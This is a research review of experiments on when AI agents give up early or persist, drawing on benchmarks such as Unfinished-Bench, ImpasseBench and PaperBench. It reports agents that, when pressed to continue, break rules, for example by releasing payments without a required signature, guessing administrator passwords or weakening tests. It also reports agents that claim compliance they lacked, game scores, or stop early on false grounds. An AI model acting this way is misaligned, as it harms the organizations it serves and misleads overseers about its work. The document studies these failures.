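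Two controlled experiments come closer to measuring the effect of wording. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave small models 24 tasks and added one instruction not to repeat failed calls. Success rose by 17 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 33), but the drop in exact repeats was too uncertain to explain the improvement. The paper suggests that the instruction may have made the models more careful or less willing to abandon a task. The models also finished in fewer steps, which fits greater care somewhat better than greater persistence.

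The other study, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that lacked a second signature. Each task ran with and without pressure to persist. The version without pressure left out Hermes's completion instructions. The version with pressure kept them, added "don't stop until it's fully done" to the request, and sent the agent back to work if it stopped. Pressure raised violations from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it.

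To isolate the effect of the opening wording, Lee and colleagues looked at the 439 pairs of runs where the model broke the rule only under pressure. In 220 of them, about half, the violation came before any message had sent the agent back. Each version ran only once per task, so chance produced some of these differences. The average rates imply that in about 85 pairs the model broke the rule only without pressure. Even if chance produced 85 of the 220 early violations, about 135 remain, which suggests that the opening instructions were enough to change what agents did.

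However, stopping was the right outcome in all of these conflicts. The experiment shows that wording can make agents persist, but not that it helps them complete tasks they would otherwise have abandoned too soon.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested the reverse instruction on analysis tasks where agents should stop if an earlier stage has failed. The prompt said that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing wrongly would earn nothing. Twelve of 13 agents still stopped correctly less than half the time. OpenAI's Astra improved from an average of 2.3 correct decisions out of 16 to 10.0, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's rate of correct stopping stayed at 23%. A different prompt, which stated the rules for when a stage may begin, raised DeepSeek's rate to 44%. Permission to stop substantially changed Astra's behaviour, but DeepSeek seems to have needed to be told when to stop.

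### Whether this is still a disposition

Qwen3-8B has a very consistent disposition if the position of the error counts as part of the agent's situation. After a temporary error in an ordinary tool message, it did not repeat the call in any of the 60 scenarios. When Woo and colleagues reran a sample of the conversations, the model produced exactly the same tokens.

But people usually describe a model's dispositions to predict what it will do in a new setting. "Qwen3-8B gives up on temporary errors" would be a bad prediction for a harness that restates errors in a user message. Averaging the results for the two positions would give a retry rate of 50%, which is wrong for both.

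This sensitivity weakens claims about ability less than claims about tendency. On Harding and Sharadin's account, if Qwen3-8B reliably recovers in one format, that is good evidence that it is able to recover. A claim about its tendency to give up has to specify the format, and probably the exact model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to treat any technique that names a model as measured on that model only, and it lists early stopping in long agent prompts as a particular issue for Claude Haiku 5.5.

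Some tendencies hold across formats. Llama-3.1-8B repeated calls that failed with a temporary error in at least 98% of cases in all four versions of the first study, and in 82% when the note came in a new turn, which suggests a general tendency to retry. But its rate of stopping after a permanent error ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the format, so a single figure for how readily it gives up would reflect the harness more than the model.

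## Experiments that make agents continue after they stop

Forced continuation lets an agent work as usual until it would have stopped, and the evaluator then sends it back to work. Instructions at the start of a run, by contrast, can change everything the agent does, including behavior unrelated to stopping. A stricter version of forced continuation gives the agent no way to end the run. In the sales task, the evaluator might intervene when the agent has apologized after three "database is locked" errors, without having read the export and with most of its steps left.

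Evaluators can get more work out of such an agent in several ways, each of which holds different things fixed.

| Method | What happens in the sales task | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option to finish | The harness never accepts the apology as an ending | Model, task and tools | The agent may work differently from the first step |
| Send a neutral message | The harness replies "continue" | Everything up to the apology | The message implies that more work is worthwhile |
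| Raise the budget | Nothing, because the agent stopped by itself | Model, task and tools | An agent that knows its limit may plan differently |
| Restart from scratch | A new run begins with the manager's request | Model, task and tools | The agent loses its progress and gets a new chance |
| Hand over the unfinished work | A fresh run or another model takes over the files and some record of the work | The state of the files and databases | The conversation, and possibly the model |

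The neutral message comes closest to measuring $r$, the share of abandoned runs that the agent would solve if it continued, because it leaves everything before the stop unchanged. The extra rounds in ToolBench-X were less neutral because the prompt also told the agent that its first attempt had failed.

### When a larger budget helps

Raising an agent's limit from 80 steps to 800 doesn't help if the agent stops and apologizes after 20. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of higher limits on a web-search agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They varied how many times the agent could call each tool while answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires web research.

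| Calls allowed per tool | Average searches made | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.8 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% |

Raising the limit from 30 calls to 100 added about half a search per question. Accuracy rose by two points, but the gain could be mostly noise because the accuracy at 100 calls has an error of about 1.2 points. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck, and it was not aware of its remaining budget.

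They then showed the agent its remaining budget after every tool result, along with advice on using it. With 100 calls allowed, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. With only 10 allowed, it rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, although the agent made just 0.6 more searches per question. So the budget display seems to have improved how the agent used its searches, not just how long it kept going.

In another test, whenever the agent proposed an answer, the harness sent a message saying that the agent still had budget and should look at other sources. The harness stopped sending these messages only after the agent had refused to call a tool five times in a row. Accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off.

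A larger budget is the right experiment when runs end because they reach the limit. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of unresolved runs hit the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working, and only 19% ended because the agent stopped early. More time could help the runs that hit the limit, but they had earned on average only 0.10 to 0.35 of the available reward, depending on the model, so many may have needed much more time.

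Token limits can have a large effect on a model's score. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the security tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. If a model's score is still rising when the budget ends, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on the model's capability.

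Models also differ in whether they can use the extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after 10 to 50 million tokens. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). This should fall at first as more runs succeed, then rise as the extra steps go to runs that have already gone wrong. The point where it starts to rise gives evaluators a rough idea of when to stop increasing the budget.

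### A stated limit is also an instruction

Raising a budget can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches the limit. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75% of whatever limit it had, even when the limit was a small fraction of the original. GPT-6 Astra worked up to every limit.

They then changed only the time limit stated to Opus. On a task to design an electric aircraft, it scored 14.3 points higher (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7) when told it had eight hours instead of four. No run reached its limit, and Opus often stopped after about an hour when told it had four. Of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit, 38 finished within four hours. To account for the whole gain, the other ten would have had to beat the average run with the four-hour limit by about 69 points, which is implausible.

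This is unusually good evidence that an early stop reflected a tendency to stop. The model, tools and task were the same, and Opus had enough time under the shorter limit to do better. GLM-5.3 did not show this effect on the same task: it worked the same number of hours and scored the same whether its limit was eight hours or sixteen. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the time limit cut off useful work should raise it without telling the agent.

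More time also stops helping eventually. On two other tasks, Cole and colleagues gave finished full-length runs one more hour, which added half a point (95% interval −1.0 to 2.0). Scores on a group of five tasks that included these two were still about 50 points below the estimated ceiling. Stopping an hour earlier therefore made little difference to these agents' scores, and the extra hour did not fix whatever kept them below the ceiling.

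These experiments matter because comparing long runs with short ones can mislead. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had 10 hours to improve a small language model. Most stopped well before the limit, and longer runs tended to score higher. In the post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr, of the evaluation group METR, argues that such scores understate what the agents can do. But *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, found no sign that longer runs produced better work, whether it compared different agents or runs of the same agent. A run can be long because it is going well or because the agent is stuck, and neither benchmark's comparison can separate these causes.

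### Taking away the option to finish

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared a basic agent that could end its run with one that could not. The task was to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch within 12 hours. The OpenAI researchers had already renamed the basic agent's "submit" tool to "end task" to discourage early use. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet still frequently finished early, saying that they were done or had met a problem they could not solve. They usually justified stopping by claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial reproduction.

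The second agent, IterativeAgent, had no tool for ending the task. The table lists its scores beside the basic agent's, with separate scores for whether the code looked correct and whether it produced the required outputs when run.

| Model | Overall: could end early | Overall: could not | Correct code: could end early | Correct code: could not | Successful execution: could end early | Successful execution: could not |
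|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 19.5% | 43.3% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | 35.4% | 27.5% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The average score for o1 was higher on all 20 papers, though by only 0.2 points on one of them. The gain for o3-mini was less even, and over a third of it came from a single paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on 14 of the 20.

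The second agent also differed from the first in more than how its runs ended. Each call to the model included an instruction to take only the next step towards reproducing the paper. The agent also had a different system prompt, and it sent the model another message whenever the model replied without calling a tool. Starace and colleagues found that the instruction to take one step at a time greatly reduced early finishing, so o1's extra 11 points may come partly from working in smaller steps.

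These changes could also explain Claude's drop. It rarely finished early in the basic agent, so it had little to gain from losing the option to finish. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and suspect Claude would have stayed ahead if they had removed only its ability to finish. Claude may also have damaged good work by continuing to edit it. Testing the old and new prompts both with and without the option to finish would separate these effects.

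Lack of time was probably not the main limit on o1's score. On a subset of four papers, its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and tripling the limit to 36 hours raised its overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Nearly all of its gain over the default setup came from writing more correct code. The share of execution requirements it met did not improve, and it met none of the requirements for matching the papers' results in either 12-hour setup. So o1 could write much more of the code than it did by default, but the experiment gives no evidence that stopping early kept it from getting the code to work.

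(These models are old. joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of long budgets on this benchmark.)

### Asking for another answer

A gentler method lets the agent submit and then prompts it to keep working. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this with six models on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. After each submission, the harness prompted the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different. In one condition the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and in the other it was also told whether the answer was right. A run ended when the tokens ran out, when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row or, in the condition with feedback, when an answer was fully correct.

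| Benchmark | Gain after the first submission: no feedback | Gain: told whether correct | Runs without feedback that ended in repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 94% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 66% |

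Even without feedback, a later submission was sometimes right when the first was wrong, so the first answer a model chooses to submit is not always the best it can do. The last column shows that on four of the five benchmarks, the models nearly always ran out of new answers before they ran out of tokens, so a larger budget would often have added little.

However, the gains depend on a generous scoring rule that counts a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. A model that offers several guesses therefore gets credit for the best one. McFadyen and colleagues note that on HealthBench, models often reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In the sales task, an agent that reports three different totals for March is of little help to the manager, even if one of them is right.

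Telling the model whether it was correct keeps it working, but it also rules out wrong answers, as a hint would. This may be why the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was almost three times as large with feedback. In most of these runs, the model had also submitted an answer. An agent that has apologized and given up may respond differently to the same prompt to continue.

Some products now use a version of this method. VentureBeat describes a command in Anthropic's Claude Code that lets a developer set a condition for finishing, such as passing a set of tests. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks whether the condition has been met and, if not, sends the agent back to work. Anthropic advises developers to include constraints in the condition, such as leaving all other test files unchanged. That seems wise, because an agent told to make the tests pass could otherwise edit the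 tests.

### Starting again

A restart can succeed without showing anything about the run that the agent abandoned. Suppose an agent finds the March total in 20% of its runs and apologizes in the rest. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five fresh runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 67\%.$$

Fresh runs give the agent more chances without changing its ability or its tendency to stop. A fresh run might also open the export first and never encounter the locked database. Success on that run would show that the model can complete the task, but not that it could have recovered after three errors.

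A fair comparison between one long run and several restarts gives both the same total number of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided one run's tokens among ten shorter runs, the chance of at least one success rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench. Restarts probably help less on TerminalBench because each new run has to redo earlier work before it can make new progress.

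These figures also assume that someone can recognize the successful run. Cole and colleagues tested a more realistic rule on five tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worked either once for the full time or twice for half the time each. With two runs, the submission was whichever attempt scored better on the examples available to the agent. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). Choosing the better short run with hindsight would still have lost by 3.4 points.

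### Handing the unfinished work to another run

When a stronger model takes over from an agent that stopped, it starts with the files and databases as the first agent left them. If the stronger model finishes the task, the task could still be completed from that point, so the first agent probably stopped too early. But the first agent may not have been able to complete it on its own.

Evaluators can also hand the work to a fresh run of the same model, giving it only a short summary. If the new run succeeds, something in the old conversation, such as the series of error messages, may have led the first run to stop. But the summary may also have helped by pointing out what remained to be done, so evaluators need to vary one thing at a time. *Handoff Debt* (2026), which studies interrupted coding tasks, keeps the first agent, the stopping point, the files and the second model the same and varies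 only the information passed on. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) instead keeps the history and the handover point the same and varies the model that takes over.

Handovers can themselves cause failures. *ContinuityBench* interrupted runs of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash at controlled points on three benchmarks and resumed each task from the live state. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%, a drop of about a third. If an agent in the sales task fails after a handover, the evaluator can't conclude that it lacked the ability to do the task, because it may have failed by losing track of earlier work.

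Passing on more information did not reliably help. A structured summary beat a summary plus the full list of past actions in 11 of 18 settings, which is close to an even split and so only weak evidence for leaving the history out. In *ContinuityBench*, the researchers also chose when to interrupt the agents. Agents that stop by themselves may have reached harder points, where resuming would work less often.

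### Repeating actions that have already taken effect

Telling an agent to keep going can lead it to repeat a payment that went through despite a timeout, or to write the same record to a database twice. Restarting is riskier because a new agent given only the original request may not know about the first payment.

*Do Not Restart* (2026) covers this problem for handovers between agents, including one after the first agent has paid an invoice. The second agent has to preserve what the first completed and do only what remains. The original request is not enough to work out what remains, and the current state of the files may not be either, so *Do Not Restart* also relies on trusted receipts from the tools.

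In a benchmark, the evaluator can restore the original state before restarting, which prevents duplicates and makes the test safe and repeatable. A high success rate after these restarts therefore doesn't show whether restarting would be safe with a real payment system.

### Pressure to finish when stopping is right

Unfinished-Bench, a study by Lee and colleagues, provides the best evidence on the downsides of pressing agents to persist. It gives agents office tasks that they can complete only by breaking a rule. The 97 scenarios take place in seven simulated organizations, and everyone who could approve an exception is away. The agent should do whatever the rules permit and then report what remains.

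The 12 models completed 13,968 runs in all. In the runs with pressure, the agent could receive up to six messages after the opening instructions, one each time it stopped before finishing. Each message had a notice that it did not come from the user, followed by an instruction to reread the request and "keep going until you have finished the requested task".

| | Without pressure | With pressure |
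|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Broke a rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Tool calls per run (median) | 22 | 41 |
| Input tokens per run (median) | 255,000 | 934,000 |

The models split sharply into two groups, which the averages don't show. Without pressure, six broke the rules in documents in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in at most 6.2%. Pressure raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b from 64.9% to 89.7%, but for GLM 5.3 only from 0.5% to 1.0%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that forced continuation is equally risky for every model.

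Agents seldom broke a rule because they had missed it. Under pressure, 98.3% of violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. A judging model reviewed a sample of cases, and in 89% of them the agent had written the rule down before acting.

Telling an agent to continue can make it abandon a good decision to stop. In one case, a research payment needed two signatures and had only one. Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign in another person's name, but the tool rejected this. It then stopped and correctly reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second message telling it to continue, it released the payment through an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user's request stated the signature rule, the same model received all six messages and still refused to release the payment.

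The comparison of opening instructions showed that about half of the added violations came before any of these messages. A further test helps explain the other half. Whenever agents stopped, the harness gave them another turn but sent only the notice that the message was not from the user. It also left out the opening instructions to complete the task. Compared with no pressure, violations changed significantly in only one of 24 combinations of model and rule position. So agents broke rules mostly because they were told to continue, not because they had an extra turn.

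The bare notice was safer but produced little extra work, with a median of 24 tool calls compared with 22 when there was no pressure. This is a difficulty for evaluators, because a message mild enough to be harmless may not push the agent enough to show whether it could have gone further.

These conflicts cannot show the benefits of persistence. The benchmark also includes a version of each scenario in which the requested action is allowed, but Lee and colleagues ran those versions only without pressure. Pressure could have improved the results: gpt-oss-20b, for example, took the permitted action in only 64% of those runs. Repeating them with pressure would show how many legitimate successes pressure adds for each violation it adds.

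The study is also limited to one harness and open models, and it did not test a model trained to persist. Lee and colleagues cite an incident OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which agents trained to persist rarely abandoned their tasks and increasingly overstepped their limits on tasks they could not solve.

### Which successes count as ability

An evaluator has to check how an agent succeeded under pressure before counting the success, and the agent's own report is not enough. In the reviewed sample from Unfinished-Bench, Gemma 4 26B claimed to have followed the rules in 12 of the 20 runs where it had broken them. Lee and colleagues therefore used the tools' logs and the final state of the data to detect violations. In OWE-Bench, reviewers examined all 2,912 main runs and found 38 in which an agent had tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. Eight of those runs had earned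 points, and Cole and colleagues reset those eight scores to zero.

This check can change the estimate of how much stopping lowers an agent's score. In the earlier example, the agent abandoned 30 of 100 runs and solved 12 of them when made to continue, which raised its score from 49% to 61%. Suppose the logs show that in three of the 12, the agent got past the lock by shutting down a colleague's running job without permission, and that in another, it guessed the right total without reading any sales data. That leaves eight legitimate successes, so $r$ falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the score with continuation falls from 61% to 57%.

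The three runs with the colleague's job show that the agent can find the process holding the lock and shut it down, which matters to someone assessing what harm it could do. But the manager asked for a sales total within the company's rules, so those runs failed the task. If the agent was permitted only to report the lock, its original apology was the better result.

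## Experiments that compare what agents judge with what they do

If an agent apologizes and stops, then finds the March total after the harness replies "continue", it could have gone on without the prompt. Its success does not show whether it had misjudged the shared folder or had judged it correctly and not acted. Better information might help if the agent had misjudged the folder, but otherwise it already had the information it needed.

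To tell these cases apart, evaluators can record an agent's judgement separately from its next action. In the sales task, the evaluator would copy the conversation after the third "database is locked" error and ask in the copy whether any untried source might contain the March figures. She would note the answer and delete the copy. The question never appears in the original conversation, so it cannot change what the agent does there. Researchers have mostly applied this idea to agents that carry on too long, and their findings apply only partly to agents that give up.

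### A search tool that stops working

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that each require two facts from Wikipedia. Every question came with its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts. An agent could search, look up a keyword or answer, and it could take at most eight actions in total.

The researchers broke the search tool by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases, so the agent saw readable text on the wrong subject and no error message. In some runs the tool failed throughout. In others it recovered after one, two or three bad results, began failing at the third result, or never failed. An agent that never gives up on the tool wastes its budget when the tool stays broken, but always giving up after one bad result loses the questions where the tool recovers.

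After each result, a scratch copy of the agent had to say whether the last result was useful, answering with the single word USEFUL or USELESS. For most agents, the researchers asked these questions afterwards by replaying the recorded runs. The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. They did not simply call everything useless, since four of the five models checked called a paragraph with the needed facts useful in 77% to 98% of cases when they first saw it. (The fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 57%.)

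These judgements rarely led the agents to stop. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. On nearly all the others, they kept searching until the budget ran out.

In one set of runs, the harness forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results in a row. This happened on 284 questions, and the model answered 114 of them (40%) correctly using what it remembered from training. In its unaided runs on the same questions, it answered only one, incorrectly. In one run, it wrote that every result was irrelevant and recalled a fact that pointed to the answer, but kept searching to the end.

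### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that stops after five useless results may not be stopping because of them. It might always answer around its sixth action, and when a tool fails from the start, long streaks of useless results occur only late in the run. Comparing how often agents answer after long and short streaks therefore doesn't separate the effect of the useless results from the effect of the number of actions taken. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on such a comparison, which made it look strongly responsive to evidence.

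They avoid this problem by comparing histories of the same length. Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In run A the agent judged all five useless. In run B it judged the second one useful and the last three useless. If the agent stops because useless results have piled up, it should be more likely to answer in run A. Let $p_{A,t}$ and $p_{B,t}$ be the shares of agents that answer after $t$ results with each kind of history. The contrast is a weighted average of the differences,

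$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(p_{A,t} - p_{B,t})}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{n_{A,t}\,n_{B,t}}{n_{A,t}+n_{B,t}},$$

where $n_{A,t}$ and $n_{B,t}$ are the numbers of histories of each kind and $t$ runs from three to six. The weights give more influence to steps with plenty of both kinds.

An agent that decides when to stop only by how many results it has received, not by what they contain, might answer 10% of the time after three results and 60% after five. Then $p_{A,t}$ equals $p_{B,t}$ at every step, so each difference is zero, and so is $\Delta$. An agent that waits until the deadline to answer also scores zero, because the calculation leaves out the last action.

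A negative value is harder to interpret because the agent in run B has seen something useful and may have a good reason to answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a model that separates the effect of each further useless result from the effect of an earlier useful one. In the unaided agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so their negative contrasts do not hide a tendency to stop as useless results accumulate.

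### What happens when agents know more

The agents may have kept searching because they did not know that they could answer from memory, how many actions they had, or when to stop. The researchers added this information to the prompt and measured $\Delta$ again.

| Addition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
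| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Harness enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission to stop barely changed how often Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B succeeded. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but without regard to the evidence. On questions where the tool recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

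The stated budget came with a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question counts as wrong. It made the three smaller models answer more often when the tool was broken, but 51% to 79% of those answers came on the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to sixteen actions, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many calls without getting more answers right. Measured by success alone, the stated budget did as well as the enforced rule for two of these models and better for Qwen2.5-7B, so an evaluator who looked only at scores could have concluded that these agents had learned to respond to evidence.

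The stopping rule told agents to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it at all, and their contrasts were far below the values under enforcement. Losing count does not explain this, because the contrast for the three smaller models stayed between −0.14 and −0.24 in another condition where the researchers wrote each judgement and the running count into the conversation and asked the agent to weigh continuing against answering.

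Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to information. It answered only one of 284 questions under the original prompt, which told it to answer by using a knowledge base and did not mention answering from memory. When the prompt allowed answers from memory and gave the stopping rule, it answered 57% of the questions on which the tool never worked. When the prompt allowed answers from memory and gave the budget and a price for each call, it answered 98.5% of them, and across all the tool conditions it did 5 points better than under the enforced rule. Much of its persistence therefore came from what the prompt left out. The timing of its answers still hardly depended on the evidence, since with the price it was about as likely to answer at a given step whether the tool had failed from the start or only recently.

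Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop even partly on the evidence. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer.

### When the harness acts on the judgement

Under the enforced rule, the harness removes the search tools once the agent itself has judged five searches in a row useless. This makes $\Delta$ positive automatically, so the informative result is the success rate. Averaged over the six tool conditions, success rose from 50% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3 to 6 percentage points for the four open models. Doubling the budget generally did not change when agents answered.

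Two controls tested what produced the gain. When the harness randomly marked results as useless, as often as the agent did, the three smaller models scored 1 to 3 points worse, so the timing of the signal matters somewhat. But a simple program that marked a result as useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement.

The rule can also make agents give up too early. The tool in the main experiment recovered after at most three failures, so a threshold of five was safe. When the researchers made the tool recover after five, enforcing the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's success by 21 points and Qwen3-32B's by 14, because the harness made them answer just before the tool started working.

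In all these tests, stopping meant answering from memory. That can work for facts from Wikipedia, but an agent in the sales task has no memory of the company's March sales and would have to invent a figure. Another test, closer to the sales task, gave the agent a second search tool that worked. The prompt described this tool as slower and more expensive, and suggested using it if the main one was not helping. With the main tool broken throughout, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main tool worked. It could therefore answer many of these questions with a working search tool, but it rarely switched to the one it had.

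### Coding agents that have seen enough

Chen and colleagues studied a related gap in ImpasseBench, their benchmark of obstructed coding tasks, without asking the agents anything. They used a program to mark the step in each run where the tool output met their standard for sufficient evidence, then counted the agent's actions before and after that step.

The benchmark takes 102 bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and adds one of twelve blockers.

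| Group | Blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; no permission to change the source; missing package; the machine running the tools fails early | Check for a way round, then report what help is needed |
| Testing blocked | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; the machine fails after an edit | Save useful work and say that it is untested |
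| Temporary faults | One failed call to the version-control tool; two failed calls to the machine | Retry and carry on |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already fixed | Check, then say so |

The required evidence depends on the blocker. When an agent cannot edit the source, it must have seen a "permission denied" error and either seen that the files belong to the administrator or tried and failed to change their permissions. If the machine stops responding, the agent must see the connection error on three calls in a row, because the temporary version of the fault gives the same error twice and then clears.

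Eight models produced 19,371 runs, nearly all in pairs. In one run of each pair, the agent had the basic tools, which already let it end the task and state that it had not verified its work. In the other, the agent also had a tool for handing the problem to a person, with an instruction to use that tool for infrastructure problems it could not fix.

With the basic tools, agents collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs with lasting barriers, at about step 7.5 on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls. Only 20% of the runs finished within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% continued to the 80-step limit.

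With the escalation tool, agents had enough evidence at almost the same step on average, but calls after that step fell to 17.5 and the share of runs reaching the limit fell to 6.7%. The effect varied greatly between models.

| Model | Solved without a blocker | Calls after sufficient evidence, basic tools | Reached the limit, basic tools | Reached the limit, with escalation tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
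| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56.2 | 41% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 59.5 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66.0 | 90% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 67.9 | 87% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 21.9 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 14.6 | 1% | 0% |

(All columns except the second refer to lasting barriers.)

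Over-persistence did not track coding ability in this experiment. The weakest coder almost never reached the limit, because it usually ended the task and admitted that its work was unverified. For Haiku and Kimi, the fall in the last column is good evidence that their persistence was a disposition, since the new tool gave them no information about the blocker and they could already have stopped honestly without it. But the tool also gave them a way to end the task that was not named "task complete", and it came with an instruction that made handing over acceptable. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

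When the machine running the tools had failed, 79% of Kimi's calls after the marked step exactly repeated an earlier call made after that step, compared with 6% of Haiku's. Haiku kept changing its commands, although none of them could reach the machine. When the models had the escalation tool, Haiku's calls in this situation fell from 74 to 3, while Kimi still made 45.

### Unsafe requests and unhelpful handovers

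Some agents tried to bypass a barrier by guessing administrator passwords, reading protected credentials or weakening the tests. Among runs with lasting barriers and sufficient evidence, 3.89% contained such a request after the marked step with the basic tools, compared with 0.68% with the escalation tool. Gemini 3.5 Flash made most of these requests in both settings.

Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected under lasting barriers came after the evidence was sufficient. This timing alone is weak support for their view that agents turn to such methods when they carry on too long, because the evidence was sufficient early and dozens of calls followed, so most opportunities for unsafe requests came afterwards. A refused permission change can also complete the required evidence, and an agent would normally try changing permissions before guessing a password. The fivefold fall after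 adding the escalation tool is better evidence that the requests came from having no accepted way to stop.

Stopping on time does not guarantee a useful handover. A judging model rated 74% of the reports to a person as containing enough information to act on. Nearly all named the blocker and the help required, but 36% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. In the sales task, "the database is locked" would be less useful to the manager than "the database is locked, and I have not yet read the export."

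Chen and colleagues call this the "evidence–action gap", which is broader than a gap between judgement and action. The marked step shows what an agent had seen, but not what it had concluded. An agent that has seen a refused permission change may still believe that another command will work, so its actions may follow from a bad judgement. The search experiment recorded judgements directly, so it can partly separate bad judgement from a failure to act on a good one.

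### Asking for help

An agent that is missing information can also stop to ask for it. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 database and software tasks. An agent could recover them by asking a simulated person specific questions. When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86% to 5%.

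These falls combine several failures, since an agent has to notice that information is missing, decide to ask for it and ask the right question. The models seemed to fail at different points. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude noticed more often, but in 45% of its failures in the paper's "alignment" category, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A language model assigned the categories, so the exact figure is uncertain, but these cases show a gap between what the agent judged and what it did.

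### What this suggests about giving up early

Claude's submissions come close to early abandonment. The agent recognized that it was stuck and could still ask for help, but it ended the run instead. However, it submitted an answer without saying that it was giving up, and the step it skipped was asking for information, which is different from retrying a failed tool.

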